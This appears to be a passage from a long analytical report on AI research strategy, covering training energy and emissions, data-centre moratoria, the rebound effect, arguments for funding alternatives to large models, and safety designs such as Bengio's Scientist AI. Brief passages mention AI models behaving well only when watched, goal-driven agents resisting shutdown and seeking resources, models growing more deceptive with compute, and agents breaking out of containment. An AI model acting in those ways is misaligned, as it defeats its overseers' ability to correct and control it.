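Some developers have begun to publish fuller accounts. In July 2025 the French company Mistral released a life-cycle analysis of its Mistral Large 2 model, prepared with a consultancy and France's ecological transition agency. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that the model had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water by January 2025. These totals cover training, use and the manufacture of servers. A typical answer of about a page caused another 1.14 grams of emissions. The programmer and blogger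 Simon Willison (2026) called this the best data available from a major lab, but complained that it doesn't separate training from use.

### Training, experiments and inference

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models in full, has also counted its experiments and failed runs. Morrison and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, a family of fairly small language models, and found that developing them used about 12.3 GWh of electricity, less than half as much as the run in the example.

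| Source of emissions | Tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 | 15% |
| Experiments, tests and failed runs | 2,757 | 65% |
| Generating training data | 675 | 16% |
| Manufacturing the hardware | 172 | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 | 100% |

A report that covered only the final runs, as most do, would have missed 85% of the emissions. Experiments and other development work took 82% of the chip-hours, not counting data generation. For Ai2's earlier models, whose emissions totalled 493 tonnes, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) put development at about 50% of the impact of training. That would make development a third of the combined total, although Morrison and colleagues later restated it as half. By either figure, development now takes a larger share, which Morrison and colleagues attribute to the growing number of training stages,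 each of which needs its own experiments.

Reinforcement learning has also become a significant use of energy. After the shared first stages, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model needed 17 times as much energy as the version that answers directly. Generating attempts at problems for the model to learn from used 87% of that energy. The chips that then updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for those attempts.

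Final training runs also account for a minority of frontier companies' compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that they took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Research and development made up about 75% of OpenAI's compute spending that year, so the final runs took about 7% of the total. Their share of the electricity could be somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

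The energy a model uses after release can overtake its training energy within months, as Stanford HAI points out. A short question to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, uses about 0.42 watt-hours. At 500 million such questions a day, total use would reach the 28.8 GWh of the example training run in about four and a half months. A medium-length request to GPT-5 at its highest setting uses about 21.9 watt-hours, so 500 million of those a day would reach the same total in less than three days.

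The water figures show a similar gap. Stanford HAI estimates that answering GPT-4o users' questions takes 1.3 to 1.6 million cubic metres of water a year. Developing Olmo 3 took about 16,000 cubic metres, though the two differ greatly in scale.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. It expects this to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA also projects that emissions from data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

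### Grid connections and local opposition

A shortage of power can cost a company far more than a carbon price would. If a delayed grid connection leaves 10,000 chips idle for six months, the lost chip-hours are worth about $88 million at $2 each. Carbon charges for running the chips over those six months would have been about $2.1 million at $100 a tonne.

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists grid connections, new transmission lines, gas turbines and transformers among the main bottlenecks for data centres. Companies in the United States have responded by planning gas power stations on their own sites. On-site gas plants may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data-centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States, though developers had begun clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the American projects. On-site gas is also an expensive way to avoid waiting for a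 grid connection. To keep the supply reliable, a company has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, and gas turbines are scarce.

Local opposition is a newer obstacle. In July 2026 New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in the United States. It pauses permits for sites that draw at least 50 megawatts for up to a year (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). The run in the example would draw 12 megawatts, so a data centre built just for it would fall well below the limit. But Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth each needed more than 100 megawatts for training.

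Many cities and counties have imposed data centre moratoria of their own. Hunter (2026) reports in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* that a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia had found more than 300 in force across 45 states by early November 2026. The group counted 73 new ones in June but only 28 in September, so the pace may be slowing. The most common length is one year. Ortiz (2026) reports in *California cities pull the plug on data centers* that local governments in California have passed or proposed at least 26 bans, moratoria or resolutions since June. On December 3, President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure, but data centres seldom need federal permits, so states and local governments still make most of these decisions.

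A moratorium on data centers delays construction or moves it to another county, and on-site gas generation changes where the power comes from, but neither requires a lab to change its research plan. A large training run that needed the chips interrupted research at Google in 2024, and a security concern interrupted it at OpenAI in 2026, so neither interruption was due to environmental costs.

Power limits could still affect the choice of research indirectly. When a lab can't add chips, its leaders have to decide which work will wait. If they prioritize flagship models and paying customers, as Google has, unusual projects will probably lose chips first. A limit that people supported for environmental reasons could then narrow the range of research without affecting the largest training runs.

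### Climate targets and reporting rules

Large technology companies made ambitious climate promises before the AI boom but have kept building. Google has invested heavily in clean energy, yet its electricity use, water use and emissions all reached record levels in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its emissions rose 18% in a year to about 14.5 million tonnes, Latitude Media reports. That increase of about 2.2 million tonnes is roughly 30 times the estimated emissions from training Grok 4.

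Companies have tended to change their targets instead of their plans. In 2020 Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon than it emits. Google called its own goal of running entirely on carbon-free energy a "moonshot". In 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said of Microsoft's goal that the moon was "five times as far away" as in 2020. Cruz (2026), in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, calculates from company data that emissions at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are roughly 60% to 80% higher than when they made their promises. Cruz writes for a consultancy that sells advice on energy-efficient AI and so benefits from concern about these emissions.

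New rules mostly require companies to measure their energy use or emissions rather than reduce them. The Decoder reports that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models use. Regulators can also consider energy use when deciding whether a model poses a "systemic risk", a classification that brings stricter duties. Providers give their energy documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it, so buyers and other researchers can't use it to compare models.

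From November 2026, California will require companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their total worldwide emissions from their operations and the energy they buy, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has hired a carbon accounting firm to help it comply, and OpenAI is working with its data-centre partners. But AI labs rent much of their computing power, and under common accounting rules the electricity it uses may count as the data-centre owner's. A lab's own figure could therefore leave out much of its training. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reports that a recent court ruling could make AI's full footprint even harder to track.

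Outside the EU, few rules specifically require disclosure of AI's energy use. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), which compares eleven jurisdictions, finds that most rules apply to data centres instead of models. A city can use such rules to learn how much power a building uses, but not whether that power went to training, experiments or answering questions (inference). The rules that cover models tend to focus on training, although inference may well use more energy.

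### The rebound effect

When a technology becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that total energy use rises. Economists call this the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when better steam engines made coal more economical and Britain burned more of it. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires efficiency to improve and demand to respond to the lower cost.

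Suppose a new chip halves the energy needed for each task. If people then do 50% more tasks, total energy use falls by a quarter. If they do twice as many, it stays the same, and if they do three times as many, it rises by half.

Recent figures for AI look more like the last case. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while the main providers had about three times as many active users in 2025 as a year earlier. If each user had kept doing the same tasks, their total energy use would have fallen by about 70%. Instead, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity. Part of this went to training, and part to new uses such as video generation and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple question.

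Leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as they did a decade ago, but the power needed to train the largest models has grown much faster. Morand and colleagues estimated the footprints of 234 models and found that energy use rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Models trained on more efficient chips tended to use more energy in total. In a simulation, training emissions still grew even when the carbon intensity of electricity fell by 25% every year from 2019.

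These results show that the energy used for training has risen despite gains in efficiency, but they don't show that those gains caused the rise. Newer models have both better chips and much bigger budgets, so efficiency and energy use would rise together even if labs would have spent the extra money without the efficiency gains. Morand and colleagues describe the trend only as "consistent with" a rebound.

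Reviews of the evidence also disagree about how well established the rebound effect is. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an assessment based on expert opinion, calls it one of the mechanisms with the most empirical support. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) finds that research on such wider effects is limited and mostly conceptual. A rebound of some size seems very likely, since labs have plenty of uses for spare compute, but nobody yet knows how much of AI's energy growth it explains.

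### Would other approaches use less energy?

Some people argue that the environmental impact of large models, like the opportunity cost that worried Bender and colleagues, is a reason to invest in other approaches. A symbolic program that plans delivery routes can run on an ordinary computer, while even a small language model needs far more arithmetic for the same job. Where the simpler program works well, it is clearly the greener choice. But this is weak evidence about which approach would be greener for tasks that only large models can do today.

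Final training runs are a small part of compute spending, which weakens the argument. If a rival method had made OpenAI's final runs ten times cheaper in 2024 and changed nothing else, it would have saved only 6% or 7% of the company's compute spending. To make a large difference, it would also have to be cheaper to experiment with and to use.

Rival approaches might also need as much compute as large models to match their capabilities. Training AlexNet, a neural network, emitted about 10 kg of carbon dioxide in 2012. Training Grok 4, also a neural network, emitted about seven million times as much. Comparing AlexNet with its competitors in 2012 would not have shown how much energy neural networks would later use. Comparing a small research prototype with a frontier model now would be just as misleading.

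The energy use of the well-funded alternatives is likely to vary a lot. Ineffable Intelligence relies entirely on reinforcement learning. When Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained this way, generating the attempts it learned from took by far the most computing power of any part of its later training. A system that learns only by reinforcement learning could use even more energy than a language model, because it can always generate more experience, while the supply of human writing is limited. Unconventional AI's chips should use much less energy if they work, but labs could use the savings for bigger neural networks.

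Developers can also save a lot of energy while still building large models. By Stanford HAI's estimates, training DeepSeek v3 caused about one-fifteenth of the emissions of training Llama 3.1 405B, although both are very large language models. A later version of Olmo 3 matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because Ai2 chose its training data more carefully. Concern about emissions is therefore a better reason to fund efficient methods and clean electricity than to fund any particular alternative to large models.

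A more efficient rival method would be most attractive to a lab that can't get more power. If its site is limited to 100 megawatts, a method that needs a tenth of the energy would let it do ten times as much work. That would be worth far more to the lab than the money it would save under any likely carbon price. But the lab would probably still use all 100 megawatts, so the site's emissions would stay the same.

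## Should the research portfolio be more diverse?

On most plausible assumptions, supporting a few alternatives to large models is a cheap way to insure against the failure of large models. But the progress of large models over the last two years has weakened the case for moving a large part of the field's resources to the alternatives. People who want more variety worry that large models will stop improving or prove impossible to make safe. Defenders of concentration reply that no other approach has produced comparable results, and that small sums spread over many approaches may achieve nothing.

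### Insurance against a stall or a hidden flaw

If large models stopped improving, researchers who had studied nothing else would have to start almost from scratch. It could be worse if models kept getting more capable while researchers found no way to fix a hidden flaw, such as behaving well only when someone is watching.

Klinger and colleagues borrow the general argument from earlier research on technology that variety is valuable when nobody knows which design will turn out best. In its *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society with more than 8,000 members, similarly asked the US government to fund "many different approaches, not just the most prominent or popular". Many AAAI members would benefit from such funding.

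Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks large language models are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. The Chinese news report *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that LeCun considers language models excellent at programming and mathematics, where the next step is fairly predictable. He thinks most of the physical world is much harder to predict, so AI needs world models.

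LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which puts the case for variety bluntly: "homogeneity kills research". The paper accepts that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum, but argues that they also narrow the search and can leave a field stuck with a solution that is better only than similar ones.

Their main technical complaint is that a language model's errors accumulate. The model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If each piece has a chance e of being wrong and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance that n pieces in a row are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 pieces and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 pieces.

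If checking removes 99% of mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.001% and the chance of getting all 10,000 pieces right rises to 90%. Reasoning models often recheck their work, and coding agents can test a program by running it. The complaint is therefore much stronger for tasks where mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that progress is fastest when researchers explore more varied solutions, but they give no data for this. Koch and Peterson's history suggests the opposite, since AI made its fastest progress while most researchers were converging on neural networks. Goldfeder and colleagues do not want to go back to hand-written rules. They accept the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that methods which benefit from more compute tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

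Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised deep learning for many years, makes a more commercial argument in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026). He argues that AI companies all used similar techniques and data, so none could keep a lead, prices fell and they struggled to make a profit. He also thinks the models are still too unreliable to justify the investment. The argument about prices is more relevant to investors than to research funders, because prices can also fall when several companies succeed at the same thing.

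An alternative works as insurance only if it would survive whatever stopped the main approach. The table compares three kinds of alternative on this point.

| What might stop large models | World models | Reinforcement learning alone | Symbolic methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little new human writing to learn from | Would help, since they can learn from video | Would help, since the system generates its own experience | Would help |
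| Too few chips or too little power | Probably wouldn't help | Probably wouldn't help | Would help |
| Nobody can verify what a large neural network will do | Probably wouldn't help | Probably wouldn't help | Would help with programs small enough to check |

Investors have put billions of dollars into neural alternatives and very little into symbolic ones. This private money therefore protects much better against a shortage of text than against a flaw that all neural networks share.

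### Combining old ideas with new ones

A neglected method can also contribute ideas to later ones. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), written for an American association of computing researchers, points out that each paradigm in AI seemed final at the time, and that its successors built on its insights.

Reinforcement learning is a good example of an approach that became widely useful long after it was first funded. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed it in the early 1980s with money from the US Air Force, but it found few uses until computers became much faster. It is now a central part of training language models. DeepMind's AlphaGo also drew on older work, combining neural networks with tree search, a technique that explores possible moves and replies.

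Some of the best recent results in mathematics also combine approaches. A language model finds a proof, and a program such as Lean checks every step by formal logic. Lean is a symbolic system, so these results give some support to Belle and Marcus, who argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* for combining neural networks with explicit reasoning and reject the idea that "scaling is all you need". But the companies that build large models adopted the combination without changing their main approach. Lean was already available when they wanted it, partly because a fairly small community had spent years developing it.

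This history is a good reason to keep small fields alive but a weaker reason to make them large, because researchers can recombine any published idea that a few people still understand.

### How long should variety last?

In Zollman's models, sharing every result can make scientists abandon the better theory too early. In an invented example, the standard method succeeds in 50% of trials and a new one in 60%, but nobody knows the new method's true success rate. Researchers test the new method 15 times and drop it if it succeeds less than half the time.

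If everyone pools the results, there is a 21% chance that bad luck makes the whole community drop the better method. If three separate groups each run five of the trials and decide for themselves, there is a 3% chance that all three drop it. Each group has less evidence, but all three are unlikely to be unlucky at once.

The same independence is a disadvantage when the new method is worse. If the method's true success rate is only 40%, pooled results mislead the community in 21% of cases, but there is a 68% chance that at least one of the separate groups keeps using it.

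Zollman therefore favours *transient* diversity, which lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. Concept Cartography's page of notes, *transient diversity*, quotes two ways to achieve it: giving researchers less information about each other's results, or having researchers who start with extreme beliefs. Zollman found that either can help, but combining them makes the diversity last too long, and the community does worse than with one alone. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems do so by maintaining transient diversity, including people's reluctance to change their minds and sparse contact between groups.

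AI research may already have some of the limited communication and strong beliefs that preserve diversity in Zollman's model. Frontier labs keep much of their work secret, and founders such as LeCun hold beliefs that a few disappointing results won't change. Later work on similar models suggests that limiting communication is usually bad advice, since it helps only under particular conditions. Paying a few groups to continue with less popular approaches is a safer way to preserve diversity than discouraging researchers from sharing what they find.

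### Fields with little data

Large models learn from vast amounts of data, which many subjects don't have. A rare disease may have forty known patients, and an engineer may have records of only three failures of a particular bridge design.

The "no free lunch" theorem helps explain why other methods can do better here. No learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a method does well on a real problem only if its assumptions fit that problem. These assumptions matter most when data are scarce. For instance, five temperature readings are enough to predict how a cup of coffee will cool if you assume it loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room. A neural network with thousands of adjustable values and no such assumption could fit the five readings perfectly and still predict the sixth badly.

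The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two students both score 90 on a test, one after ten hours of study and the other after a thousand, the first learned far more efficiently. They would look equal on a benchmark that records only the score. In 2019 Chollet created the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. He later co-founded Ndea, a company that uses neural networks to guide the automatic writing of small programs.

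Two independent researchers, Case and Danger, tested a purely symbolic program called AlexNot on these puzzles in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per puzzle. Its score matches the best three entries in the 2025 contest at less than one five-thousandth of the cost, and a person can read every step of its reasoning. Leading language models now score much higher.

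AlexNot combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, higher than either alone. A version of AlexNot also rediscovered known equations in physics, biology and business from a small amount of noisy data. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that more symbolic reasoning could make AI cheaper and easier to check, though they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

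A large model can sometimes make up for scarce data with what it has learned elsewhere. A model trained on most of the medical literature may need only a few cases of a new disease to recognise it. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of the value of specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is itself a neural network. Scarce data are still a reason to fund specialised tools, but many of those tools can use deep learning.

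### Designs that might be easier to verify

Some people want alternatives to large models trained to act as agents because they think such models may never be safe enough. The most developed proposal is the Scientist AI that Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is trying to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that danger comes mainly from combining great ability with goals. An AI system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both make success more likely. The paper proposes building AI that understands the world but has no goals.

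A Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that might explain the data and assign each a probability. An inference machine would use these theories to answer questions such as how likely a drug is to damage the liver. At a Davos panel covered in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), Bengio compared the system to a scientific law, which gives honest predictions without favouring any outcome.

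Companies could also keep using ordinary AI agents, with such a system as a guardrail. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that this would destroy records someone needs. If the owner has set the limit at 1%, the software blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more compute. Its training objective would have only one best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more compute should bring the system closer to that solution. In experiments they cite, current models instead became more prone to deception when trained with more compute. They would ask the system what would happen in a world where the system did not exist, to stop its predictions from influencing the events they describe.

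This might not be enough, for several reasons. A neural network would do the inference, so a real system would only approximate the ideal one, and nobody knows how close it would have to be. A user could also turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. Companies can also sell an agent that does a day's work more easily than a system that only answers questions. Using the system as a guardrail seems most promising, though it would have to model an agent's plans well enough to detect a subtle danger in them.

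Other researchers want mathematical proof of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a system with three parts: a model of the world, a precise statement of what must never happen, and a program that proves the AI will stay within those limits.

Proving that a system is safe is easy when the system is small. A computer can check all 1,024 combinations of a traffic-light controller's ten internal switches and confirm that none gives a green light in both directions. A neural network that takes black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to check one by one. AAAI (2025), in a report on the future of AI research, asks whether formal verification of safety is "hopeless in the age of neural networks". Even a valid proof would apply only as far as its model of the world was accurate.

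One way around the problem is to verify a network's output instead of the network. If a language model writes the traffic-light controller, the same check of 1,024 combinations will show whether the controller is safe, and nobody has to understand the model. This reduces the need for a new paradigm, since the untrusted part can be an ordinary large model. The method works wherever people can state precisely what they want, but nobody can state precisely what counts as good advice or an honest summary, so it can't address large parts of the safety problem.

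### What large models have achieved since 2025

The best evidence for concentrating research on large models is what those models can now do. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many disciplines. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools such as web search.

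By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. Todd had predicted only 32% by the end of the year, though he was more optimistic than most forecasters.

Models have also solved problems that nobody had solved before. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. These results are harder to dismiss than benchmark scores because the models could not have memorised the answers.

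No rival approach has a record comparable to that of large models. A funder who moved a tenth of the funding for large-model research to alternatives in early 2025 would have gained a small chance of finding something better, but might have delayed some of the results large models have produced since then.

The record is strongest in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Pachocki accepts that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than skills that are hard to measure. Proofs and programs are easy to check, so they suit reinforcement learning particularly well. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against the prediction that large models would stop improving altogether than against LeCun's main claim, which concerns the physical world and allows for success in mathematics and programming.

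### What researchers expected in 2025

Many people expected scaling to reach a limit. Fortune (2025) argued in February that pure scaling was hitting a wall. It quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said in November 2024 that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had warned that scaling laws were not physical laws.

In AAAI's survey of 475 people for its 2025 report, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. More than 60% believed that a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for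 human-level intelligence, scientists agree* linked the result to an apparent stagnation in new models. It quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who called the gains from scaling since GPT-4 "incremental and expensive".

The stagnation ended, and over the next 20 months models improved far faster than these comments suggested. Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts found that almost everyone had underestimated progress.

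It is harder to settle whether the 76% were wrong about AGI because, as The Decoder points out, the field has no agreed definition of AGI or test for it. The answer also depends on what counts as scaling a current approach. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, a method that was new in early 2025. Someone who doubted that training larger models only on more text would be enough may have been right, but the companies kept using neural networks and changed how they trained them.

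A particular recipe for training large models may well stop working every few years, but the whole paradigm is less likely to stall. That would happen only if researchers couldn't find another recipe that uses the same chips, data and skills, and so far they have found one each time.

The survey's results also reflect who answered it. About 67% of respondents worked in universities, where few people have seen a frontier lab's unpublished results. AAAI's members also include many specialists in approaches other than large models, who know more about the weaknesses of those models but have reasons to hope that their own methods will be needed. Only 31% of respondents answered the questions about AI with physical bodies, and AAAI warns that this group was self-selected. Three-quarters of them considered embodiment important for the future of AI.

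### When a small budget achieves nothing

Spreading money over many approaches may leave each with too little for a fair test. Suppose a funder has $1 billion, and it costs $300 million to find out whether an approach works at full scale. If the funder splits the money evenly among ten approaches, each gets $100 million, which might produce a promising prototype but can't pay for a full-scale test. With three approaches, each gets about $333 million, enough to find out whether it works.

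A funder can get more from $1 billion by spending it in stages. It could pay for 20 pilot projects at $10 million each and then give $400 million to each of the best two. But this works only if the pilots show which approaches are promising. Neural networks would probably have failed such a test in the 1980s. AAAI notes that the training methods Geoffrey Hinton and others developed in the mid-1980s performed fairly poorly at the time because computers were too slow to apply them to practical problems.

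Pachocki goes further and regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling. He argues that meaningful progress on algorithms tends to go with access to compute. On this view, a researcher who wants to find something better than today's large models should work with the largest computers available, which are in frontier labs. But the correlation may also arise because labs with the most compute attract the best-known researchers.

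The threshold is much lower for some approaches. AlexNot runs on an ordinary processor, and two people can develop a program like it. Spreading money thinly does the most harm to approaches that need thousands of chips, so a portfolio might contain many small projects on symbolic methods but only one or two large ones on world models.

### Safety work on the systems that companies build

People who worry about safety also disagree about whether to fund new designs. If companies deploy large models for the next ten years, safety research on those models will protect people during that time, while research on a different kind of AI will protect them only if companies switch to it.

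Suppose, using invented numbers, that large models have a 90% chance of staying dominant and a safety method for them has a 50% chance of working. Research on that method then has a 45% chance of being useful. A new design has a 20% chance of working and, if it works, a 25% chance of being adopted by leading companies, so research on it has a 5% chance of being useful. The new design would have to prevent nine times as much harm to be an equally good use of the money.

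Research on a design that has no goals could still be worth funding, because it might remove a danger that a better way to train large models may reduce by a third. Guardrails also improve the odds of success, because a company can add one to the agents it already sells.

Pachocki has two further reasons to concentrate on large models. He thinks that, without help from more powerful AI, researchers are unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise, so OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher that can work on alignment. He also calls defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, since people will need them to secure computer systems against dangerous AI, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Defence is a reason to keep up with whatever attackers use, which for now means large models, but it doesn't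 show that large models are the best way to build AI that people can trust.

### Do AI agents make alternatives cheaper to explore?

AI agents now do much of the work of running experiments, which might make unpopular ideas cheaper to test. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Case and Danger used Claude to help with code and research when they built AlexNot.

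How much this helps depends on whether labour or compute is the main expense. In this example, agents cut the cost of labour by 90%:

| Project | Labour before | Compute | Total before | Total after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small symbolic program | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $190,000 | 81% |
| Large world model | $900,000 | $9 million | $9.9 million | $9.09 million | 8% |

The small project now costs about a fifth as much, while the large one costs almost as much as before. Agents should therefore help most with approaches that need little compute, including many symbolic ones. Agents also use compute, which the example leaves out.

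Agents may also strengthen the main approach. They have learned from far more code and papers about neural networks than about other kinds of AI, so they are probably better at improving a language model than at inventing an unfamiliar kind of AI. Frontier labs have the most agents and choose what those agents work on. Fortune reports that people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what researchers hand over to agents. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

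If AI agents keep improving, funders could also have less reason to pay people to maintain a neglected field for years, because a thousand capable agents might rebuild it from its published papers in months.

### What is an alternative worth?

Suppose large models have a 10% chance of stalling, and that continued research on an alternative would save five years if they did, because the tools, trained researchers and early results would already exist. The expected benefit of that research is then 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 years of progress.

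The table varies both numbers.

| Chance of a stall | One year saved | Five years saved | Fifteen years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 years | 0.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 10% | 0.1 years | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 30% | 0.3 years | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |

Someone who holds the view in the bottom right corner should value the alternative 225 times as highly as someone who holds the view in the top left, and sensible people could hold either.

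These values assume that the alternative works. If it has only a 20% chance of working, a value of half a year falls to 0.1 years. If five alternatives each have an independent 20% chance, there is a 67% chance that at least one works, so together they are worth 0.34 years. But if the stall comes from a flaw that all five share, they may be worth hardly more than one.

This insurance also delays work on large models. Suppose the field moves 1% of its resources to alternatives for ten years, and this slows work on large models by 1%. The delay is 0.1 years, or about five weeks. One alternative with a 20% chance of working would, on average, save just enough time to make up for that delay. Five such alternatives sharing the same money would save more than three times as much, provided that each still had enough for a fair test. If instead the chance of a stall were 2%, and a working alternative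 would save one year in a stall, even an alternative that was certain to work would save only about a week on average.

The true delay is probably shorter. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found, 1% less compute raises a language model's loss by only about 0.05%. Returns diminish this steeply because the field already spends so much on large models, which is also why moving the first few billion dollars to alternatives would slow progress only slightly. Moving 30% or 40% of the resources would slow it much more, and the calculation gives little support for that unless a stall is likely.

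If large models had a hidden safety flaw, they might keep improving anyway, so the harm could not be measured in years of lost progress. A safer alternative would then be valuable because governments and companies would find it easier to stop using a dangerous technology if they had a replacement.

### Where the two sides disagree

LeCun and Pachocki differ most clearly on how likely AI progress is to stall. LeCun thinks that training on language leaves out most of what there is to know about the world, while Pachocki sees no sign that larger computers have stopped making AI more intelligent. They agree about mathematics, so progress in robotics would be better evidence than more solved mathematical problems. LeCun's case would be much weaker if large models learned to do unfamiliar physical jobs after a few hours of practice, and stronger if they kept failing at this while their mathematics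 improved.

They could agree about that and still disagree about how quickly researchers could revive an alternative. Neural networks took about 26 years to get from the influential 1986 paper on training them to AlexNet in 2012, which suggests starting early. But researchers spent much of that time waiting for faster computers, and more grants would not have shortened it much. Those computers now exist, at least for methods that can use the same chips. Frontier labs copied OpenAI's reasoning method within months, so they could probably switch to world models fairly quickly if AMI Labs showed that these worked better. A method based on formal logic would take longer to revive.

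The critics of large models also disagree with each other about safety. LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their limits, and blames them on badly designed containment (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Bengio considers agents so dangerous that he wants to build AI without goals. Both want a world model at the centre of the system, but LeCun would use it to predict the results of actions so that the system can plan, while Bengio would use it only to answer questions. If AMI Labs succeeds, it could produce the kind of capable agent that Bengio wants to avoid.

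The calculation in years also assumes that faster progress is good. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing faster than people can make it safe might welcome a five-year stall, and would consider an alternative that ended it harmful. Pachocki himself hopes that AI companies will voluntarily slow down until they agree on safety standards. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible should back the alternatives most likely to work if large models stall, while those who want slower progress have a reason to fund Scientist AI or better methods of proof, but little reason to fund world models.

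## How much compute should safety research get, and who should give it up?

Proposals for safety research's share of compute or research budgets range from 5% to a third, and none is based on a measurement of how much safety research needs. The extra compute would have to come from customers or capability research. In the most detailed model of that choice, the better source depends on assumptions that nobody can yet test.

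### Where the proposed shares come from

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes, which would leave at most twice as much for everything else. If Anthropic's one-week estimate that 6% of its research compute goes to safety is right, the rest of its research gets almost 16 times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because budgets also cover salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety research. The proposed third reflects how important these researchers think the subject is, but it isn't an estimate of what the money would achieve.

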